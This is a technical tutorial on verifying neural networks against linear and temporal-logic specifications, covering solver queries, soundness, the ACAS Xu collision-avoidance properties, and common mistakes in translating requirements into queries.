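# Verifying neural networks against linear and temporal-logic specifications

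## What it means to verify a network against a specification

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to check a network against a written specification. An engineer writes a specification that defines a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. A program then either proves that every allowed input leads to an output that meets the condition, or finds an allowed input that leads to one that doesn't. The techniques come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs. It dates back at least to 1949, when Alan Turing wrote a proof that a small routine for computing factorials was correct.

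Turing's kind of proof does not carry over directly to neural networks, as Albarghouthi explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). Turing could compare his routine with the mathematical definition of factorial, but there is no such definition for recognising cats in a picture, which is why people train a network to do it. They can still write down narrower statements, such as that a slight change in brightness must not change an image's label from dog to zebra, or that a collision avoidance network must turn an aircraft right when another approaches from the left. A specification is a set of such statements in a formal language, and a network can meet all of them and still perform its task badly.

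### The network as a function

In a feed-forward network, values flow from input to output through layers, without loops. The network therefore computes a fixed function: the same input numbers always give the same output numbers. Each layer first forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and adds a constant, the bias, to each sum. It then applies an activation function to every result. A very common choice is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces a negative number by zero and leaves a positive one alone. Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, a paper on re-checking networks after compression, write layer k as

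x_k = W_k · x̂_(k−1) + b_k,  x̂_k = max(0, x_k)

where x̂_(k−1) is the output of the layer before, the matrix W_k holds the weights and the vector b_k holds the biases. The last layer stops at the weighted sums. Training chooses the weights and biases; by the time verification starts they are plain constants.

A network small enough to compute by hand has all of these parts. Let N take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and compute

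y = N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

One hidden unit has weights 1 and 1, and the other has weights 1 and −1. All biases are zero, and the output layer adds the two results.

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

N is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph is made of flat pieces. Where x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both positive, y is 2·x1, and where both are negative, y is 0. The pieces meet along the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear, and most exact verification methods depend on this property.

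### Checking all inputs

Most properties of a network have the form "whenever the input satisfies P, the output satisfies Q", where P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but whose output fails Q, and one is enough to make the property false. For N, let P be the full range of allowed inputs and let Q be y ≤ 1.5. The input (1, 0) in the last row of the table is a counterexample because it satisfies P but gives y = 2.

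Testing is good at finding counterexamples when they are common. About 14% of the input square violates y ≤ 1.5, so ten random inputs will include a violation nearly 80% of the time. The property y ≤ 1.99 is also false, but only about 0.25% of the square violates it, so a hundred random inputs will usually include no violation. N has only two inputs, whereas a network that reads images from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 784.

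An attack program can improve the search by following the slope of the network's output towards a violation instead of guessing. But *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), a report on an annual contest between verification tools, notes that a failed search does not imply that the property holds. The 2025 contest included a set of test problems called SoundnessBench. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every property in this set is false, and its designers deliberately placed some of the counterexamples where the standard attacks have trouble finding them.

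Proving that a property holds for infinitely many inputs takes an argument, because testing can only check finitely many of them. For the property y ≤ 2, the argument is short. For any numbers a and b, max(0, a) + max(0, b) equals the largest of 0, a, b and a + b. So y is the largest of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1, and none of these can exceed 2 while both inputs stay between −1 and 1. A verifier has to find an argument that covers every input for networks where nobody can find one by inspection.

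### Why the solver receives the negation

Solvers search for values that make a list of conditions true together. A property about all inputs does not look like that kind of problem until one turns it round. "For every x, P implies Q" fails exactly when some x satisfies P while the network's output does not satisfy Q. The solver therefore receives P, the equations of the network, and not-Q. For N and y ≤ 1.5 the query is:

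- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y > 1.5

The query is satisfiable, meaning it has a solution, such as x1 = 1, x2 = 0, y = 2. Any solution is a counterexample. With y > 2 as the last line instead, the query has no solution, so it is unsatisfiable and the property y ≤ 2 holds.

Newcomers often find this confusing, since "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. Giving the solver Q instead of not-Q is a worse mistake, because the result looks reassuring. With y ≤ 1.5 in the last line, the solver can return (−1, 0.5), where y = 0, which shows only that some input satisfies the property. VNN-COMP uses the negated form throughout. Its rules treat a specification as the definition of a counterexample, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In a VNN-COMP specification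 file, y > 1.5 therefore describes the outcome that the engineers want to exclude.

Apart from ReLU, every condition in the query above is linear. A linear inequality compares a weighted sum of variables with a constant, as in x1 + 3·x2 ≤ 10. A linear equality sets such a sum equal to a constant and is equivalent to two inequalities, so x = 0 is true exactly when x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 are both true. ReLU can be written as a choice between two linear cases. Either z > 0 and the output equals z, or z ≤ 0 and the output equals 0.

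Many useful conditions are not linear. For example, *SanDRA* (2025) checks a language model's driving decisions against a version of the German safe-distance rule that compares the gap between two cars with an expression containing the squares of both speeds. Nonlinear formulas are harder to decide. Albarghouthi notes that the best known algorithms for polynomial inequalities take doubly exponential time in the worst case, and that no algorithm can decide every formula once functions such as cosine are allowed.

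SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers decide such formulas. They handle conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not", and the "theory" supplies the meaning of the individual conditions. In pure logic, "x ≤ 0" and "x ≥ 10" are unrelated statements that could both be true, but the theory of linear arithmetic rules out that combination.

### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

A verifier is a tool that takes a network and a query and returns a verdict. "Holds" means it has shown the query to be unsatisfiable, and "violated" means it has found a counterexample. "Unknown" means it ran out of time or its method was too coarse to decide, so this verdict is not evidence either way.

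A sound verifier never returns "holds" for a false property. A complete verifier always returns "holds" or "violated" if it has enough time. Either quality is trivial to get without the other. A program that returns "unknown" for every query is sound, and one that returns "holds" for every query is complete.

Definitions of soundness vary slightly between papers, which matters when reading a tool's documentation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls an algorithm sound if every property that it predicts to be true is true. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires every counterexample to be genuine, so a tool that sometimes reports a false counterexample could be sound under the first definition but not the second. Wrongly reporting that a property holds is the more worrying error, because anyone can check a counterexample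 by running the network on it, but there is no similarly quick way to check a proof.

Many fast verifiers are incomplete by design. They replace the network's exact behaviour with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If the larger set satisfies Q, the network does too, so a "holds" result is still reliable. If part of the larger set violates Q, the verifier cannot determine whether the network does. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes this result as a "don't know" state for a property that may well be true. For N, bounding each ReLU separately gives only y ≤ 4, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 3, even though y never exceeds 2.

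### Behaviour over time

"P implies Q" concerns a single evaluation of the network. A car evaluates its controller repeatedly, and the requirements on it concern a run, which is a sequence of states, one per time step. The same difficulty arose with ordinary software. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Lamport recalls starting from Robert Floyd's 1967 method, which proved preconditions and postconditions for programs that take an input and stop. Most of the programs that interested Lamport were not supposed to stop, so he generalised Floyd's two kinds of statement into safety and liveness.

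A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, define it precisely as a property for which every violating run has a point after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A finite run can therefore refute a safety property. For example, a forty-second recording of a car leaving its lane refutes the property that the car always stays in its lane, but a recording of the car staying in its lane for forty seconds does not prove it, because the car could leave later. "P implies Q" is also a safety property under this definition, where the bad thing is a permitted input followed by a bad output.

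A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite run can refute it, because every finite run has some continuation that makes the property true. For example, a car that has not turned left after an hour may still turn left later. But a finite run can sometimes confirm a liveness property. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor point out in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) that an observer checking whether a good state is eventually reached can stop watching as soon as one occurs.

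*Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) observes that code that does nothing meets every safety specification. For example, a parked car never exceeds the speed limit. But requiring only that something happen "eventually" is rarely what users want, since they care about getting a result within, say, two seconds. Adding that deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, because a failure can be observed once two seconds have passed. A verification tool that can only examine a limited number of steps can therefore still refute a requirement with a deadline.

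Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, supplies operators for writing such requirements precisely. Munhoz Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections*, give examples of two of them. "Always stay below 50 km/h" means that a condition must be true at every step, while "Eventually turn left" means that it must be true at some step, now or later. Their specification uses both operators to require that each vehicle always obey the traffic rules, always keep clear of vehicles with higher priority, and eventually reach its goal, which the parked car never does.

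Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code tells a driver at a stop sign to stop behind the line and wait for a safe gap in the traffic. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, present a version in temporal logic: the car stays stopped until there is a safe gap, and the gap must last until the car enters the junction. The usual temporal-logic "until" is stricter than the English word, because it requires both that the car stay stopped at every step before the gap and that the gap eventually come. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as an example of a property that is neither pure safety nor pure liveness, and they prove that every property is a combination of the two. For rule 171, the safety part is that the car never moves off too early, and the liveness part is that a gap eventually appears. If traffic never lets up, a car that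 waits forever violates the formula even though it has done nothing wrong. Whoever formalises the rule therefore has to decide whether the car's specification should require a gap to arrive.

### The network alone and the network in a loop

Networks are verified in two situations. In the first, the network is checked on its own, against a property that relates a single input to its output. Examples are checking N against y ≤ 1.5 and checking what a collision avoidance network advises for each arrangement of two aircraft within a given range. The solver needs only the weights and the property.

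In the other situation, the network controls the speed or heading of a physical system, which engineers call the plant. The plant's new state then determines the network's next input. The network and plant form a closed loop, and "always", "eventually" and "until" apply to the runs of that loop. A car can drift out of its lane during a run even if every steering command stays within its limits. To catch this, the verifier also needs equations of motion for the plant, and its verdict depends on how well they describe the real vehicle. Because the feedback passes through the plant, the network itself remains feed-forward, and the solver can describe it with the same weighted sums and ReLU cases at every step.

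## Turning a safety requirement into a property of the network

A verifier cannot use the requirement "The aircraft must not collide with other traffic" because the requirement doesn't mention the network's inputs or outputs. An engineer has to translate words such as "near" and "ahead" into ranges of input values, and express good advice as a condition on the outputs. This translation usually omits part of the requirement, and anyone who relies on the verifier's result needs to know which part.

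The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties for a set of networks that approximate it. These properties are still among the test problems in the annual verification competition.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu tells an aircraft, the ownship, whether to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its developers stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore trained networks to imitate the table, and the resulting 45 networks take up less than 3 MB. Seven quantities describe an encounter:

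| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | feet per second |
| τ | time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | seconds |
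| a_prev | previous advisory | one of five |

Angles are measured counterclockwise from −π to π, so an intruder with a positive θ is on the left. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the nine values of τ between 0 and 100 seconds and the five possible previous advisories, a_prev. Each network takes the other five quantities as input.

Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers and returns five scores, one for each advisory: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The advisory with the lowest score is selected. Most classifiers select the highest score, so a property written with that convention will have its inequalities reversed.

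### What the ACAS Xu properties cover

The table gives five of the ten properties, with the thresholds from the appendix of *Reluplex*. Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians.

| Property | In words | Input conditions | Output condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | A distant, much slower intruder keeps the clear-of-conflict score low | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1145; v_int ≤ 60 | clear of conflict ≤ 1500 |
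| φ3 | No "clear of conflict" for an intruder straight ahead and approaching | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | clear of conflict is not the lowest score |
| φ4 | No "clear of conflict" when overtaking an intruder straight ahead | ρ and θ as in φ3; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1000; 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | clear of conflict is not the lowest score |
| φ5 | Strong right turn for a near intruder approaching from the left | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.136592; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 | strong right is the lowest score |
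| φ8 | With large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", no new turn | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −3.141592 ≤ θ ≤ −2.356194; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; both speeds from 600 to 1200 | clear of conflict or weak left is the lowest score |

φ1 addresses false alarms. However, a score below 1500 need not be the lowest of the five, so a network can satisfy φ1 and still order a turn.

φ3 addresses the most serious failure, which is giving no warning before a head-on collision. Its thresholds describe a very late moment. The aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet apart, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn begun at that point would move the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet. φ3 also covers only half of the head-on encounters. Exactly opposite headings correspond to both π and −π, so the condition ψ ≥ 3.10 leaves out the equally dangerous headings between −π and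 −3.10. φ4 is narrower still, since ψ = 0 includes only exactly parallel courses.

Unlike φ3 and φ4, φ5 specifies the direction of the turn, which guards against turning into the intruder. Katz and colleagues checked φ5 on only one of the 45 networks, the one for τ = 0 and a previous advisory of "clear of conflict".

φ8 guards against needless turns. Here the solver found a counterexample, an input where the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to remove it by retraining. φ2 failed far more widely. It uses the input conditions of φ1 and requires that clear of conflict never have the highest score, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. Katz and colleagues decided that this was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.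 In this case the property was at fault. The verdicts alone would not have distinguished the two cases, since both came back as "violated".

The choice of networks is also part of a property. Katz and colleagues excluded three networks from φ3 and φ4, those for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and a τ of 60 seconds or more, presumably because no turn is needed when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for another minute. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition checks φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks, so a "violated" verdict in the competition does not always indicate a hazard.

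None of the ten properties rules out a collision. Katz and colleagues leave it to future work to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions.

### Recurring kinds of property

A second aviation example covers kinds of property that the ACAS Xu set lacks. Collins Aerospace, which also studied formal methods with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in *IPC Project ForMuLA*, proposed a benchmark of three networks that estimate a mechanical component's remaining useful life from a time window of sensor measurements. An estimate that is too high could leave a worn part in service.

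| Kind | General form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output range | for every allowed x, the output lies between l and u | the small network N from the previous section never exceeds 2 |
| If-then | if x satisfies P, the output satisfies Q | given ranges of sensor readings lead to a remaining life in an expected range |
| Ordering of scores | if x satisfies P, score i is below the other scores | φ5 of ACAS Xu |
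| Local robustness | if no input differs from x0 by more than δ, the decision stays the same | small changes to the sensor readings barely change the estimated life |
| Monotonicity | if x ≤ x′, then N(x) ≤ N(x′) | a shift of the readings in one direction moves the estimate in the expected direction |

N illustrates some of these properties. Within δ = 0.1 of the input (0.5, 0.25), both of its weighted sums stay positive, so its output is y = 2·x1, which stays between 0.8 and 1.2. N is monotone in x1 but not in x2, because N(0, −1) = 1, N(0, 0) = 0 and N(0, 1) = 1.

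Local robustness is popular because specifying it takes very little knowledge of the task. An engineer only has to pick an input with a known correct answer and choose δ. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), for example, check the local robustness of networks that detect faults on board a satellite. Choosing δ is difficult. When Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary points on one ACAS Xu network, one point had a counterexample at δ = 0.05, while others had none even at δ = 0.1. The robustness properties in the Collins benchmark allow 2 to 16 of the inputs to change by 5% to 40%. A robust answer can also be wrong, since the property only requires the network to answer consistently near x0.

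*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) points out that extending local robustness to all inputs makes no sense for networks that output categories. A classifier has to change its answer somewhere, and inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close but have different labels. Katz and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that nearby inputs produce similar scores, but they could prove this property only for small networks.

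Checking monotonicity over a whole region means comparing the network's outputs at two unknown inputs, so the solver needs two copies of the network. The Collins properties avoid the second copy by fixing one input at a given point, where the network's output is a constant. The other input is that point shifted by 5% to 20%.

*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* recommends writing partial specifications that state necessary conditions for correctness. The ACAS Xu properties are an attempt at this, although φ2 turned out not to be a necessary condition.

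### Dividing a requirement between the network and everything else

A stronger approach starts from the requirement on the whole vehicle and works out what the network must contribute. Consider a car with a braking network and the requirement that it never hit a stationary obstacle. Suppose that:

- the car never exceeds 15 m/s;
- its brakes slow it by at least 6 m/s²;
- its distance sensor is wrong by at most 2 m;
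- the network issues a command every 0.1 s;
- the first measurement of any obstacle is above 22.25 m.

From 15 m/s, the car needs 15²/(2 · 6) = 18.75 m to stop. It can travel another 1.5 m between two commands, and the obstacle can be 2 m closer than the sensor reports. These add up to 22.25 m. The car therefore stops in time if, at any speed up to 15 m/s, the network commands full braking whenever the measured distance is 22.25 m or less. This requirement on the network is an ordinary "P implies Q" property with linear conditions.

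The network's property is the guarantee, and the five items in the list are the assumptions. If the road is icy and the brakes slow the car at only 3 m/s², the car needs 37.5 m to stop and may hit the obstacle, even though the proof about the network is still correct. Only the speed limit is part of the query, so somebody has to check the other assumptions separately. Readers can easily take a verdict reported without the assumptions to prove more than it does.

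The fixed threshold is crude, since a car at 5 m/s needs only about 2 m to stop. A threshold that matched the stopping distance exactly would not be linear, because it would include the square of the speed. Engineers can instead split the speeds into bands and use a fixed threshold for each.

Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, discuss a braking system that must recognise obstacles in camera images. They write its requirement as a temporal formula: whenever the car is moving, its distance to any obstacle exceeds Δ. They argue that engineers can usually state such system-level requirements precisely, but that dividing them among components is hard when one component is a perception network with no specification of its own. In earlier work they derived constraints on the network's inputs from the system requirement. They describe these constraints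 as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, which is much weaker than a guarantee.

### From English to temporal formulas

Requirements usually start as English sentences, which are vague about timing. Engineers using FRET, a requirements tool from NASA, write in a restricted form of English with fixed places for the condition, the component, the timing and the response. An example is "Whenever intruder_near the advisor shall within 2 seconds satisfy turn_advised". The tool translates this into a temporal formula: always, if intruder_near is true, then turn_advised becomes true within 2 seconds.

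The engineer still has to define intruder_near. In signal temporal logic (STL), a temporal logic for real-valued signals, every basic statement compares a function of the state with a threshold (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). The engineer could therefore define intruder_near as 6000 − ρ ≥ 0.

Some temporal formulas can be verified without analyzing time. If a formula has the form "always, P implies Q", and P and Q refer only to the network's inputs and outputs at the same step, then proving "P implies Q" for every input is enough. A feed-forward network has no memory, so the proof applies at every step. To check a requirement such as "within 2 seconds", the verifier also needs a model of the plant.

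Missing parentheses can change a formula's meaning. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must never visit a busy conference room. They print this part of the formula as □C_busy ⇒ ¬C, where □ means "always". By the usual convention, □ applies only to C_busy, so the formula means that if the room is always busy, the robot is not in it now. A robot that walks into a meeting satisfies this as long as the room is free at some later time. The intended formula is □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C).

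In *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022) use a logic whose formulas depend only on what has happened so far, so a monitor can evaluate them while the system runs. Its main operator is "since". "A since B" is true if B was true at some step up to now and A has been true at every step after that. The logic is first-order, meaning that formulas can contain variables and phrases such as "for every object". They refer to detected objects, positions and times, never to values inside the network. Fully automatic verification is generally no longer possible once formulas can refer to data in this way, so Bensalem and colleagues focus on testing and monitoring.

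In English, one rule for an automated parking system is that if the car is not stopped, it has not sensed a red light within the last second. The formula instead forbids the car from moving continuously for more than one second after it senses a red light. If a car senses a red light, rolls for another half second and then stops, it breaks the English rule but satisfies the formula. The formula is arguably the better rule, since no car can stop instantly, but a reviewer who read only the English would approve a different requirement from the one the monitor enforces.

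Another of their rules allows an object detector at most one miss in any X frames. The formula requires the detector to have been correct in each of the X − 1 frames before any miss. In this logic, a statement about a previous frame is false if that frame does not exist, so a single miss in the first frame violates the formula, although the English rule permits it.

When nobody has written the requirements down, engineers can try to infer formulas from recorded behaviour. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) surveys such methods for linear temporal logic. An inferred formula describes what a system did, including any errors, so somebody still has to decide whether the system should behave that way.

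### When the input is an image

Bensalem and colleagues also formalise pedestrian detection as the requirement that, for every pedestrian within X metres of the car, the detector reports a pedestrian at almost the same position. The formula refers to people who are actually there, so a tester can evaluate it using labelled recordings, but a solver has only the pixels and the network. Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, perhaps impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception.

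Linear inequalities are especially unsuitable for specifying which images show a pedestrian. If two images satisfy a list of linear inequalities joined by "and", their average does too. A photograph of a pedestrian in a light coat against a dark wall and its negative both show a pedestrian, but their average is a plain grey rectangle. Any such list that admits both pictures therefore also admits an image with nobody in it. Joining many lists with "or" would avoid this in principle, but somebody would have to write all the lists.

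Local robustness avoids the problem because a person has already labelled the starting image. The proof covers only that image and slight variations of it, which are a tiny fraction of what a camera will record.

Another option is to put a generative model in front of the network. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark with a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The generator produces an image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. Since the generator is also a neural network, it and the controller form a single network with four inputs. "Within two metres of the centre line" then becomes a pair of linear inequalities. The property to verify is that the controller's output stays within a margin of a linear function of the state.

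The cGAN benchmark uses the same idea for images of a vehicle ahead. A conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN) consists of a generator that produces images matching a given condition and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. Here the generator receives a distance and four noise values, and the discriminator also estimates the distance from the generated image. The property requires this estimate to stay close to the input distance. It could hold even if a person looking at the image would judge the distance differently.

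Seshia and colleagues describe the general scheme as a space of meaningful features, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, and a renderer that turns them into pixels. The renderer does not have to be a trained network. *CAMUS* (2019) uses a simulator and states properties over the simulator's parameters.

However, the guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. The cGAN generator has five inputs, so its images form at most a five-dimensional family, whereas even a 32-by-32 image has more than a thousand pixels. Images with glare, or with a type of vehicle missing from the training data, may lie outside that family. The generator can also draw the wrong scene, such as a car at 25 metres when the input was 20. A verifier cannot detect either problem, so somebody has to compare the generated images with real ones, which provides statistical evidence rather than proof.

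*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second trained network to recognise stop signs. The property is then that if the recogniser detects a stop sign, the driving network must slow the car down. This works directly on pixels, without a generator. But if the recogniser misses a sign, the property doesn't require the driving network to slow the car down. Regulators could supply reference recognisers, as the paper suggests, which would at least make the recognition errors the same for everyone.

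If perception and control are separate components, the approach from the braking example often seems cleaner. Engineers can assume a bound on the perception error, prove the controller's property under that assumption, and use recorded data to measure how often the error exceeds the bound.

### Mistakes in translation

Engineers usually rescale a network's inputs before training, so that feet and radians have similar magnitudes. Every threshold in a property must then be rescaled too. For ACAS Xu, distances are rescaled by subtracting 19,791.091 and dividing by 60,261. The threshold in φ1 is 55,947.691 feet because that becomes exactly 0.6. Scores are rescaled differently, so 1500 becomes about 3.99. If an engineer rescales the inputs but leaves the 1500 as it is, the solver checks whether the score stays below roughly 561,000 in the original units, which is worthless because it will almost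 certainly hold. Robustness radii need the same care, because δ = 0.1 on the rescaled inputs amounts to about 6,000 feet of distance and 36 degrees of heading.

Mixing the two scales within one condition is worse, because it can leave P with no solutions. For example, no distance is both at least 55,947.691 and at most 0.68, the rescaled upper limit. "P implies Q" then holds vacuously, whatever Q is, and a sound verifier will correctly report "holds". To catch this, an engineer can give the solver P alone and confirm that it finds an input, then run the network on that input and convert the numbers back into feet and degrees.

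That check does not catch every vacuous formula. Bensalem and colleagues give a small example of a formula meant to forbid keeping a file open for more than 90 seconds. In simplified form, it requires that for every closing time t1 there is a time t2 such that, *if* t1 − t2 < 90, then the file was opened at t2. If t2 is 100 seconds before t1, the "if" part is false and the whole conditional is true, so a file that stays open for an hour satisfies the formula. The 90-second limit belongs after the "then". The simplest way to find such an error is to test the formula on a run that should violate it.

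Some input regions contain situations that never occur. φ1 concerns an unmanned aircraft flying at 1,145 feet per second, which is faster than sound at sea level, and an intruder flying at no more than 60 feet per second, or about 36 knots. Individually realistic ranges can also combine into impossible situations, such as a window of sensor readings with jumps that no real component could produce. In a control loop, the network's earlier outputs may keep the system out of a region. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) notes that a worst-case analysis that ignores this can flag states as unsafe even though the system would never reach them.

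A region that is too large does less damage than one that is too small. It can produce irrelevant counterexamples, but an engineer can examine and dismiss them. If the region is too small, like the one-sided range of headings in φ3, the verifier reports that the property holds, with no sign of the error.

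## Writing inequalities and equalities as solver queries

A query is a list of conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, nearly all of them linear inequalities. To write a query, an engineer has to combine inequalities with "and" and "or", negate the correct part, and keep track of how many separate queries result.

### Half-spaces and their combinations

A linear inequality on the outputs y1, …, ym has the form a1·y1 + … + am·ym ≤ b, or a·y ≤ b for short, where a1, …, am and b are constants. Its solutions form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. For ACAS Xu, the outputs COC, WL, WR, SL and SR are the scores for clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The condition COC ≤ 1500 in φ1 puts weight 1 on COC and 0 on the other scores. "Strong right scores no higher than strong left" becomes SR − SL ≤ 0, with weight 1 on SR and −1 on SL.

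Conditions joined by "and" describe the points that lie in all of the half-spaces, which form a convex region with flat sides. Most ACAS Xu properties define their input ranges this way, with a lower and an upper limit for each of the five inputs. Conditions joined by "or" describe the points that lie in at least one of the half-spaces, and these can form several disconnected pieces. Fast algorithms can decide whether linear inequalities joined by "and" have a solution, but each "or" adds cases. People therefore usually write queries as an "or" of "and"s. VNN-COMP specifications have this form for both inputs and outputs, according to Ladner and colleagues.

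An "or" can also appear in the precondition. To include the head-on encounters that φ3 leaves out, an engineer would write "ψ ≥ 3.10 or ψ ≤ −3.10". A single range covering both groups of headings would also include every heading between them, so the solver has to check two input boxes.

### Negating the output condition

The engineer leaves P unchanged and negates only Q. Negating Q turns each inequality a·y ≤ b into a·y > b. It also turns "and" into "or", because "A and B" fails when either part fails, and "or" into "and", because "A or B" fails only when both parts fail.

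φ3 requires that COC not be the lowest score, so at least one of the other four must be below it. The negation is COC ≤ WL and COC ≤ WR and COC ≤ SL and COC ≤ SR, which fits into one query. φ5 requires that SR be the lowest score, which is four inequalities joined by "and". Its negation is COC ≤ SR or WL ≤ SR or WR ≤ SR or SL ≤ SR. That makes four queries, one for each score that could match or undercut strong right. φ5 holds only if all four are unsatisfiable, and a solution to any of them refutes it.

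φ8 allows either COC or WL to be the lowest. Negating it mechanically gives sixteen combinations, since any of four scores could undercut COC and any of four could undercut WL. But if neither of these two is the lowest, one of the remaining three scores must be below both, so three queries are enough.

| Property | Required | Violation to search for | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ3 | COC is not the lowest | COC is at or below all four others | 1 |
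| φ5 | SR is the lowest | one of the four others is at or below SR | 4 |
| φ8 | COC or WL is the lowest | WR, SL or SR is at or below both COC and WL | 3 |

If P also contains an "or", each pair of input and output cases needs its own query, so two input boxes and four output cases give eight queries. For an image classifier with 200 classes, local robustness has 199 output cases, one for each wrong label.

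Nested conditions can grow much faster. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark based on the object detector YOLO, in which the property holds if at least one predicted box still finds the object with enough confidence, so a violation requires every box to fail. If each box can fail in two ways, through low confidence or a wrong label, ten boxes give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations.

### Strict inequalities and ties

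The negation of y ≤ 2 is y > 2. For the small network N from the first section, using ≥ instead of > would change the verdict, because no input gives y > 2, but the input (1, 0) gives y = 2 and so satisfies y ≥ 2.

Some tools do not accept strict inequalities. Agate, a new entrant in the 2026 competition, could not yet read them when its developer submitted it. Replacing > with ≥ is safe. A query for the property y ≤ 2 would normally contain y > 2, and with y ≥ 2 the solver checks the slightly stronger property y < 2 instead. If it finds no solution, y ≤ 2 also holds. If it finds one, the engineer has to check whether y is exactly 2, which the original property allows. Replacing ≥ with > is unsafe. To check y < 2, the query must contain y ≥ 2. With y > 2, the query would be unsatisfiable, and the engineer would conclude that the property holds even though (1, 0) violates it.

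In ACAS Xu, the boundary case is a tie for the lowest score. If COC and SL tie, the advisory depends on how the software breaks ties. The queries in the table use ≤, so they treat a tie with a forbidden advisory as a violation, which is the cautious choice. For φ8, mechanically negating the property with ≤ would also flag a tie between COC and WL, even though both advisories are acceptable.

### Equalities

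An equality in the precondition becomes two inequalities in the same query. For example, φ4 fixes ψ = 0, which adds ψ ≤ 0 and ψ ≥ 0. An equality in the postcondition, a·y = b, has to be negated. Its negation is a·y < b or a·y > b, and each case needs its own query.

For N, consider the property that y = 2·x1 whenever x1 ≥ |x2|. The absolute value is easy to remove, since x1 ≥ |x2| means x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≥ −x2. Both queries contain these conditions:

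- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and x1 + x2 ≥ 0
- y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

One query adds y > 2·x1 and the other adds y < 2·x1. The second line makes both ReLU inputs non-negative, so y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1. Both queries are therefore unsatisfiable, so the property holds.

Without the precondition x1 ≥ |x2|, the two queries give different answers. The input (−1, 0.5) gives y = 0, which is greater than 2·x1 = −2, so the first query is satisfiable. The second still has no solution, because y is the largest of four numbers, one of which is 2·x1. The output of N can therefore exceed 2·x1 but never falls below it.

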